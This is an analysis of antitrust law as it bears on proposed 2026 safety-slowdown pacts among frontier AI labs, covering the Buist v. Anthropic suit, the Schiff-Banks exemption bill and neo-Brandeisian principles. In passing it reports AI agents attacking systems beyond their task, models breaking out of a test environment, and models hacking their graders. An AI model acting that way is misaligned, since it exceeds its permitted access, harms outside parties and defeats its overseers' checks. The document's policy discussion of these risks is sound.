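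The ban on boycotts makes a cap less necessary, because the five cannot agree to stop working. But the hospital knows it could not replace them, so the five may not need to threaten anything. Couriers, whom a platform can replace within days, need a boycott much more, so the ban hurts weak groups more than strong ones.

The EU's test would not exclude the anaesthetists either. A hospital has more than 10 staff, so the Commission would presume it was the stronger side. The test uses the buyer's size as a substitute for its strength and does not measure how easily it could find other sellers. The threshold is also low. A restaurant with 12 staff would count as a strong buyer even if it were bargaining with all forty couriers in town.

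Australia's ceiling causes the opposite problem for fruit and vegetable growers. In 2023 only 272 growers (1.6 percent) had turnover of A$10 million or more. They include many of the big supermarkets' suppliers, yet they may still be tiny next to Coles or Woolworths. The Horticulture Council wants the ACCC to consider letting suppliers of any size bargain collectively with large retailers. It points out that the ACCC already ignores size when franchisees bargain with their franchisor.

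The council argues that this would be safe because growers' groups tend to stay small, supermarkets might not pass on higher costs, and shoppers can switch to other produce. But if the groups stay small, the proposal would help growers less, because a supermarket can usually buy from growers outside the group. If the groups grew large, supermarkets could pass higher wholesale prices on to shoppers, as in the earlier example of producers who combined against a single retailer. The council suggests a time limit or a higher turnover ceiling as a safeguard. A cap on the group's share of supply would address the risk more directly.

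The EU guidelines would not help these growers, because growers sell goods and farming has its own competition rules. The Commission also considers the buyer's strength only after limiting the guidelines to people who work on their own, so a courier who hired two other riders would probably lose protection, even against the largest platform in Europe. An American trucker who buys a second truck has a similar problem under the labor exemption.

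Australia tests a business's turnover only when it joins a bargaining group. A business that joins with A$9 million in turnover and grows to A$50 million keeps its protection in that group, while a rival with A$11 million cannot join. This way, members don't lose their protection if successful bargaining pushes their turnover above the ceiling. But a group that describes itself broadly enough may never need to file a new notice, which would test its members again, so it could eventually consist mostly of large companies. Because the A$10 million ceiling doesn't rise with inflation, it can also exclude businesses that haven't grown in real terms. The Horticulture Council wants the ACCC to index the ceiling and to count only a grower's income from the crop under negotiation.

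The EU avoids the problem of growth by requiring people to meet its criteria whenever they negotiate and conclude an agreement, but this makes the protection less certain. A designer who earns 60 percent of their income from one small studio can bargain with it alongside others in the same position. If the designer finds more clients and that share falls to 40 percent, the protection may end before the next round of talks.

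In June 2026 Australia added an exemption that lets businesses in every sector, weak or strong, coordinate in response to supply disruptions caused by the conflicts in the Middle East, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC issues first 'exceptional circumstances' class exemption* (2026). The ACCC could issue it only after the treasurer declared that the disruptions were causing significant harm to the economy or consumers, and it expires on December 22. Because the exemption depends on an emergency and a minister's decision, it is a closer model for an agreement among powerful AI companies than either test of weakness.

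## The 2026 proposals for AI labs to slow down together, and the lawsuit against them

Like Australia, the United States has a procedure for letting powerful companies coordinate in an emergency. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, which gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 for pandemic supplies. The heads of four frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, had no such agreement when they endorsed a slower pace of development on September 12, 2026, so nothing protected them from section 1 of the Sherman Act. Four consumers sued the companies within a week. The defendants were not weak sellers, since Anthropic was heading for a valuation above $2 trillion that month and OpenAI for one of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu reported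 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

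He did not propose a halt. Labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries settle on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
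- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

The antitrust problem is with democratic coordination. Amodei called some forms of it "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

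His rivals answered the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right." Early that afternoon, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

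Altman accepted something like that dare on September 14, when he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California on September 18. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made a horizontal agreement to improve their competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The alleged harm is that a slowdown reduces the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

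The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's post as an acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan notes that the complaint does not accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety. That accusation is unnecessary because a sincere motive is no defense under the per se rule.

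The companies' best defense is probably that they never agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than similar behavior by competitors and a bare assertion that they conspired. Three executives praised a rival's essay, but they did not agree with its author on a maximum pace of development or a date, and Hassabis said outright that the details were open.

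The consumers could reply with *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A theater chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in every letter, and asked each to impose the same restrictions on cheaper theaters. The distributors went along. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. Amodei's essay also made a proposal to competitors who could each tell that the others had seen it. But the distributors changed their conduct, and the consumers would have to show that the labs had at least committed to changing theirs. Their best evidence is Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work. It does not mention Musk's company, SpaceXAI, so the case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the case against the other labs.

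The complaint also cites the companies' request for a waiver as evidence that they knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without permission as evidence that they meant to. The first inference seems weak, because a company may ask for permission precisely because it has not yet acted. OpenAI's decision not to wait is more awkward for the defense.

Damages would be hard to calculate, since nobody knows how good the models would have been without the coordination. OpenAI announced a large set of new products on September 29, eleven days after the suit. If a court found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $360 million after trebling, which they could easily afford. An injunction would probably matter more to them, because it could forbid the coordination.

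Antitrust class actions usually take months to reach a first ruling, so the case is probably still at an early stage.

### Why safety is a poor defense

If the labs agreed to slow down, they would need a justification that antitrust law accepts. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why that would be difficult. An agreement among rival labs to pause is an agreement to limit output, which courts normally treat as illegal per se, like price fixing.

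A slowdown in research differs somewhat from the usual output restriction, in which producers sell fewer barrels or tons, because the labs could still sell as much of their existing models as customers wanted. But buyers lose something when rivals agree not to improve a product, and enforcers have objected to such agreements before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

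If the labs argued that their pact protected public safety, they would face the precedent of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, which the society said would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without examining whether it was true, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition and that customers who can choose among competing offers will weigh safety along with price. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

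Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. A collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, but the town that buys the bridge has strong reason to want it to stand. A company that buys a more capable AI model bears only a tiny part of the risk that the model helps somebody else build a weapon, so the Court's assumption that buyers will insist on safety is much less convincing for AI. A judge who accepted this argument would still have to get around the Court's refusal to make an exception for dangerous products.

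The labs would do better to argue that their cooperation improves their products. If four labs share their tests and catch flaws that each would have missed alone, customers get more reliable models, and a court can count that as a benefit to competition. The claim that competition in AI is itself too dangerous is not a defense a court can accept. Many real pacts would rest on both arguments, but so far the labs have mostly argued in public that competition is dangerous.

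### Which pacts carry the most risk

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a detailed scheme for coordinated pausing, which Felstead analyzes. Under it, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose Lab A finds that its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Lab A stops work on the model, and the other labs stop developing similar models when they learn of the result. The labs then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

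Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and the legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. The table also includes two looser kinds of cooperation, sharing risk information and running common tests, which are ranked using the general principles in section 1.

| Kind of pact | What the labs do | Probable legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Very low |
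| Shared risk information | Tell one another about dangerous capabilities, attacks and failed safeguards | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and release plans |
| Common tests | Use the same tests, but decide separately what to do about the results | Low to moderate |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Substantial |
| Binding agreement | Promise one another to pause under set conditions | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |

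A lab that pauses on its own does not violate section 1, which does not cover what one company does alone. The other labs could follow its example, as the makers of harvesting machines followed the price leader in *International Harvester*. This is more practical for a handful of frontier labs than it would be for ten thousand drivers. But training runs, unlike prices, are not public. Embedded evaluators who published what they saw would make it easier for each lab to follow the others without an agreement.

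Sharing information about risks mostly doesn't harm competition. If one lab finds that a training method makes its models try to hack the software that grades them, the others can avoid the same mistake and still compete to release first. But a lab that warns its rivals about a capability in its next model may also reveal when it plans to release that model, which would let them compete less hard.

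Common tests are a kind of industry standard, which courts generally judge under the rule of reason. They carry more risk because the companies that write a standard can use it to keep others out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of a national electrical code. The steel interests had argued that plastic was a fire hazard. A test that cost $50 million to run might similarly shut out startups while being a small expense for OpenAI.

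The shared auditor is the hardest proposal to classify. Each lab contracts only with the auditor, which Felstead considers more defensible than a direct agreement. Uber has made a similar argument about its agreements with drivers. But if Lab A's model fails the audit, Lab B has to stop too, even if its own model passed, and customers lose Lab B's product. If each lab signed only because the others were signing, a court could easily find that the labs had agreed with one another through the auditor.

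Even a binding agreement might escape the per se rule. The labs could argue that courts lack the "considerable experience" with such pacts that *Alston* calls for, or that the pause is a necessary part of a larger joint safety program. Either argument might succeed, but few lawyers would advise a company to rely on it. Felstead expects a lab's general counsel to worry first about a long court fight and the class actions that could come after it, with damages tripled. State attorneys general could also sue, whatever federal enforcers had promised.

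### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For a pause to be credible, it said, labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead points out that these features also establish that competitors have an agreement and what its terms are.

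The labs cannot leave them out, as a hypothetical example with two labs shows. The table gives the value of each outcome to the labs in billions of dollars, including the risk of a disaster.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| Lab A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If Labs A and B both pause, each gets $6 billion, and if both race, each gets $4 billion. If only one races, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $1 billion. Each lab therefore gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would rather pause together. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked all labs in an open letter to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

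Now suppose the labs agree on a $4 billion penalty for cheating. A lab that cheats while the other pauses still gains $2 billion before any penalty, so the pact holds only if an auditor would catch cheaters more than half the time.

Ordinary cartels have the same problem. A member that secretly undercuts the agreed price gains at the others' expense, so durable cartels watch their members and punish cheating. Plaintiffs usually have to find evidence of this in emails and phone records. With a safety pact, the audits, notices and penalties would be in a signed document. The labs could then no longer argue that there was no agreement, which looks like the strongest defense in *Buist*. They could argue only that the agreement was a good one, which is a much weaker defense.

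### The bill by Schiff and Banks

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, have proposed an exemption. Their bill, S. 5105, is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would protect any two or more companies that do either of two things:

- exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk
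- agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI in order to reduce such a risk

The bill would therefore cover an actual slowdown as well as discussions about one, but only if the slowdown addressed a covered risk. These risks include AI that helps make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or escapes the control of the people responsible for it. They also include theft or hostile use by countries such as China, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of these harms. Labs could agree to slow down to prevent runaway self-improvement, which is Amodei's main worry, but not to give workers time to find new jobs, although Amodei also lists economic disruption among the dangers.

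Before starting a slowdown, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so two labs could apparently begin the same day they send the notice. The notice would stay secret, and the government could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

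To qualify for the protection, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of their action serving any other purpose. If a three-month delay saved each lab $500 million in computing costs, the labs could say that the saving was a side effect, but a plaintiff would demand their internal documents and look for evidence that an executive welcomed it. The plaintiff would also cite Amodei's September essay, in which he recommends coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

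Private plaintiffs could still sue, and a lab could raise the exemption only as a defense. If it failed to prove its purpose, it could owe triple damages. The attorney general could stop even a pact with a genuine purpose by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance by letting Chinese developers overtake American ones. Amodei similarly says that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

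The bill bars companies from using the exemption to fix prices, divide markets or organize boycotts, but this ban covers only information sharing. Agreements to slow down are subject only to the purpose test. A price agreement would not qualify for the exemption, because it does not delay or limit AI. But two labs that divided the field, with one giving up biology models and the other giving up coding agents, could at least claim that each was limiting development to reduce a risk. Extending the ban to slowdown agreements would close this gap.

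The bill could not protect anyone from foreign law, either. A slowdown by labs that sell in Europe might still violate Article 101.

The bill would probably not have helped the defendants in *Buist*. It requires notice before an agreed slowdown, and they had sent none before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began working together, unless they sent it privately. They could have relied only on the part of the bill that covers shared information.

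Supporters tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, as news publishers had tried without success in 2022. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before negotiations over the legislation. That version does not seem to have survived. Lawyers were still debating in mid-November whether Congress should grant any exemption.

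### The administration's response

The Trump administration preferred to let the companies police themselves. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new name for AI). The accord calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

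The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to coordinate only by meeting regularly and establishing "standards and best practices" for safety. But the accord's central sentence makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, 2026). The reported terms include neither a slowdown nor antitrust protection. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

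The six companies are in the low-risk part of the table as long as they discuss how to audit a model. If they used the same meetings to decide when to release one, they would no longer be low-risk, and the president's informal approval would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of their program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

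The labs also asked for more than the accord gave them, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors from catching up, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking permission to limit development by agreement (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

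A slowdown among the leaders would not by itself keep anyone out. If four labs hold back and a fifth does not, the fifth catches up, which is why Sacks and others worry about China. The leaders would be protected from competitors only if the government also imposed the limits on everyone else, or if the common safety rules cost too much for small companies to follow. Ferguson was therefore right to look at the two requests together. The leaders might also gain simply by agreeing to spend less on a race that is costing all of them enormous sums, which would help their profits whether or not it made anyone safer.

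### What antitrust experts told the Chamber

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which sued to stop Seattle's drivers from bargaining together, asked a group of antitrust experts in November whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber does not name the experts or say how many took each side, so its account is better evidence of the range of their views than of how common each view was.

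Those who opposed any special treatment disagreed about what to do instead. One wanted direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to protect the public. Another thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety under existing law. A supporter of guidance warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

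Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A lab could describe a testing program and get an answer before starting it. The letters would be useful for milder kinds of cooperation, but for a slowdown they have the same weakness as the FTC's 2025 statement on contractors, because they do not bind private plaintiffs like the consumers in *Buist*.

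One expert warned that if the agencies announced that they would weigh lost competition against gains in safety, they would be doing what *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids, and other industries would soon ask them to count jobs or the environment as well. This expert still preferred guidance, because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can correct a statute. But if the guidance respects the 1978 decision, the agencies cannot promise much to labs whose only reason for slowing down is that racing is dangerous.

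### Amodei's second essay

By November 30 Amodei had turned from a pact to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and a general pacing of the frontier. Labs that slow down because a statute requires it are not conspiring, as Felstead notes, and competitors may lobby together for such a law.

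Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps don't require another company's consent, so they carry almost no antitrust risk. But they leave every competitor free to continue, and the Anthropic Institute had warned in June that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else.

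## Does the principle rule out safety pacts among AI labs?

By the time Amodei turned to legislation at the end of November, several neo-Brandeisians had opposed the antitrust exemption that the labs wanted. They would rather have the government restrain the labs than have the labs restrain one another. But neo-Brandeisians draw on at least three principles when they defend joint action by drivers or farmers, and these lead to different answers for AI. Two of them, offsetting greater power and dispersing power, give almost no support to a slowdown pact among the leading labs. A third, public accountability, could support one if public officials controlled it.

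### What antimonopolists have said

Hanley and Rao (2026) respond most directly to the labs in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. They therefore seem to accept that the labs will talk to one another, though they treat the talks as a stopgap and expect the government to take over.

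Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout, a prominent neo-Brandeisian, argues more broadly against special treatment in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She objects that AI companies want immunity from collusion laws, their own regulator and federal preemption of state laws, all of which would free them from ordinary law. In her view, ordinary law already deters dangerous products because investors avoid companies that could owe enormous damages. She credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

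Teachout adds that labs can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would let them form a cartel "immune to the usual pressures of liability". But an antitrust exemption doesn't change negligence law, so it isn't obvious why the cartel would be immune. A pact could still weaken liability indirectly. When a jury decides whether a lab was careless, it will look at what other labs do. If all the labs have agreed on the same precautions, each can cite the others in its defense, though that defense could still fail. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution.

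Lina Khan's known comments are less specific. Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants* reports that in April 2024, as chair of the FTC, she said there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion" for AI. She was describing the law as it stood, more than two years before the labs asked Congress to change it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that she recently pointed out the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. That suggests she would prefer enforcement to a pact, but neither comment rules out an exemption.

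Other antimonopolists wrote about AI before anyone proposed the 2026 pact. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the industry as an oligopoly and argue that rules set in advance will work better than antitrust suits brought afterward. The Open Markets Institute, in its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), objects that the Trump administration's planned AI policy equated innovation with protecting monopolistic technology companies, and calls for antitrust enforcement in AI. Both works express distrust of the companies that would join a pact, but their main concern is economic power, not runaway AI.

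Some of the most detailed arguments for protecting safety pacts come from AI policy specialists such as Felstead. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill by Senators Schiff and Banks. Its authors work with an institute that advised the sponsors, so they are defending a bill they helped to shape.

### Whom would the labs be offsetting?

Drivers combine against Uber, and American publishers wanted to combine against Google. A pact among AI labs to slow development would not be aimed at a more powerful company. Customers would have to wait for better models, and few of them can dictate terms to Anthropic or OpenAI.

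The labs do depend on some powerful suppliers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company has a near monopoly on making advanced chips, and that the Justice Department was reportedly investigating Nvidia, which designs many of them. If the labs bargained jointly over chip prices, they could at least claim to be offsetting their suppliers' greater power. A slowdown might also lower chip prices by reducing demand, but the labs don't give that as their reason for wanting one.

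Each AI lab complains that it cannot slow down while the others race. That pressure comes from competition, which section 1 of the Sherman Act exists to protect, rather than from a stronger party with whom the labs must bargain.

Neo-Brandeisians think some competition is harmful. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) describes efforts to revive the idea of "fair competition", under which businesses could not gain an advantage by lowering quality or exploiting workers. A lab that skips safety tests to release its model first is arguably competing unfairly in this sense. But enforcers could act against that lab without any agreement among its rivals.

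Sanjukta Paul's most radical proposal is to treat a cartel no more harshly than a single firm of similar size. That would not help the labs either. Enforcers would be very unlikely to let Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI merge their AI businesses, so a pact among them would fail her test.

Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that they too are weak compared with Google. According to ProMarket's *Big Tech*, Asad Ramzanali and Joel Thayer argue that Google built its position in AI with cash, computing power and data from its illegal search monopoly. But a pact cannot offset Google's power if Google is part of it, and would let Google pull ahead if it is left out.

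Small labs have a better claim. Suppose ten startups each need a set of dangerous-capability tests that costs $5 million to build. If they build one together, each pays $500,000 and can check its models almost as thoroughly as a much larger company. The same startups might bargain jointly for computing power with a cloud provider that also sells a competing model. The principle of dispersing power supports both agreements, and the principle of offsetting power supports the second. Some of the startups might fall below Australia's A$10 million ceiling.

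However, an agreement among these startups to slow down would do little for safety, because the leading labs would keep going. Restraint by the leading labs would matter most, but they have the weakest claim to coordinate under the principle.

### Four pacts under three principles

Whether the principles rule out a pact depends on the kind of pact. The answers in the table are inferences from the principles, not positions that Teachout, Hanley or Khan has taken.

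| Pact | Offsetting greater power | Dispersing power | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing risk information | No support | Acceptable if small labs can join | Acceptable if officials can see what the labs share |
| Common tests | No support | Acceptable if startups can afford the tests and help write them | Acceptable if a public body approves the tests |
| Agreed slowdown | No support | Opposed | Possible if a public body sets the limits and can end them |
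| Joint refusal to release a model | No support | Strongly opposed if favored customers still get access | Possible for a short time if officials oversee who gets access |

The principle's lack of support for a pact does not mean that the pact should be illegal, only that the labs need some justification other than their own weakness. Sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw may need very little justification, because the labs still compete on everything else.

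Teachout's view that labs can already share such information is probably right for most warnings, but company lawyers have been more cautious. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, through which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies exchange safety information. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He said they had not discussed how to counter it.

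The forum also has no startup members. When Brandeis defended the hardwood mills that exchanged market reports, he stressed that they were small and scattered. A neo-Brandeisian could accept the forum's exchange of warnings but still insist that it admit smaller developers.

Joint testing before release could prevent more harm than testing afterward, but it would also show each lab what its competitor was about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 focused on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have feared antitrust scrutiny if they tested unreleased ones. A public testing body, or an independent one under public supervision, could find the flaws without giving the labs that information about each other.

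An agreed slowdown conflicts with the principle of dispersing power because it lets a few executives decide how quickly everybody else gets a new technology. A joint refusal to release a finished model could be worse, since the labs could keep using it themselves.

Labs can have a good security reason to limit a release. The Just Security article explains that Chinese labs can distill whichever American model is easiest to reach, so an American lab gains little by restricting its model if a competitor offers a similar one to everybody. The American labs might therefore agree to give new models only to trusted partners at first.

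The labs would then have to agree on whom to trust. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket in 2026, raises this problem with Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 companies early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos to fix flaws in important software. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors secured theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike got a tool that smaller security firms did not. Singh thinks the project might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Anthropic is normally free to choose its customers, so the stronger concern is what the partners agree to do together.

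If every lab chose the same partners, the companies left out could not turn to another lab for a comparable model. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy blueprint from Vanderbilt University, proposes forbidding AI developers from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers in price, speed or quality. Such a rule might allow a delay for security but make it harder for labs to favor large companies.

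### When the harm falls on outsiders

Supporters of a slowdown can argue that the labs' size is irrelevant. A bargaining exemption corrects unequal power between a buyer and a seller, while a safety pact is meant to prevent harm to people who take no part in the sale. When a product harms such outsiders, competing companies make too much of it. An agreement to produce less could then make society better off, however powerful the companies are.

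The earlier cartel example shows how this could work. Demand is P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs $20 to make. Suppose each unit also does $40 of harm to outsiders. Under competition, the price is $20 and buyers take 80 units. They gain $3,200 beyond what they pay, but outsiders suffer $3,200 of harm, so society gains nothing overall.

The full cost of a unit, including the harm, is $60. Output is best when the last buyer values a unit at exactly that much, so 100 − Q = 60 and Q = 40. A cartel would still choose this output, because selling 40 units earns it the most. Buyers then gain $800, the cartel earns $1,600 and outsiders suffer $1,600 of harm, for a net gain of $800.

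The match is a coincidence, because it depends on the harm being $40. The table covers other levels of harm. Its last three columns give society's total gain, or the gains to buyers and sellers minus the harm to outsiders.

| Harm per unit | Best output | Cartel's output | Gain under competition | Gain under the cartel | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80 | 40 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $3,200 |
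| $20 | 60 | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,800 |
| $40 | 40 | 40 | $0 | $800 | $800 |
| $60 | 20 | 40 | −$1,600 | $0 | $200 |

The cartel does better than competition whenever the harm exceeds $20 per unit. People who think racing to build more capable AI could be disastrous therefore have a serious argument for even a badly designed pact. Neo-Brandeisians cannot answer it just by saying that the labs are powerful.

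They can answer that the cartel's restraint does not depend on the harm. Its members look only at their own revenue and costs, so they sell 40 units at every level of harm in the table. That is half as many as they should sell if the product is harmless, and twice as many as they should if each unit does $60 of harm. The cartel also keeps its $1,600, while the people it harms get nothing.

Teachout's remedy does better on both counts, at least in the example. If courts made sellers pay for the $40 of harm each unit causes, competing sellers would charge $60 and sell 40 units. Outsiders would get $1,600 in compensation, and the sellers would make no cartel profit. If the harm turned out to be $60, the price would rise to $80 and sales would fall to 20 units, the best level.

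Liability works less well against a catastrophe. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion takes a 1 percent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the lab can lose at most its $2 trillion, so its expected loss is at most $20 billion. Liability alone would give it far too little reason to be careful. Teachout wants new safety laws as well as stronger liability, and this gap is a good reason to have both.

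AI also differs from the example in ways that help the labs' case. The danger depends more on what a model can do than on how many copies a lab sells, so the labs would keep selling their existing models during a slowdown, and customers might lose less than they would to an ordinary cartel. A lab's owners and staff could also die in a disaster their own models caused, whereas an ordinary cartel has no stake in the harm to outsiders. The labs therefore have some reason to slow down more as the danger grows, though they would still ignore most of the risk to everybody else.

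A pact like the one Alaga and Schuett propose, which ties each pause to a failed safety test, could more closely link the labs' restraint to the harm it is meant to prevent. But the labs might choose a convenient test, such as one their models could pass in time for a planned release. The pact would be easier to defend if someone other than the labs wrote the test.

### Pretext and the problem of control

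Many critics, including Hanley, Rao and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, doubt the labs' motives. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, then released it without the predicted harm. The example is a fair warning about the industry's habits, but it is weak evidence about the current danger. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

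Motives also matter less than they seem to. In the example, the cartel would sell 40 units and keep $1,600 whether its members were sincere or cynical. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, believes Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. An executive can honestly believe a slowdown is necessary and still prefer the version that suits his company.

A more useful question is what the labs are willing to give up. A lab that wants only safety should be willing to let a public body set the limits, to open its records, and to lift the slowdown when the danger passes. Amodei's support for legislation counts in his favor, because a statute could impose terms that Anthropic would not have chosen.

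He has also answered the charge that safety rules protect large companies. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favored exempt developers with low revenue or training spending. This is a good answer for legislation if the thresholds keep pace with costs, but it is less reassuring for a private pact, because the members could change the thresholds without asking anyone.

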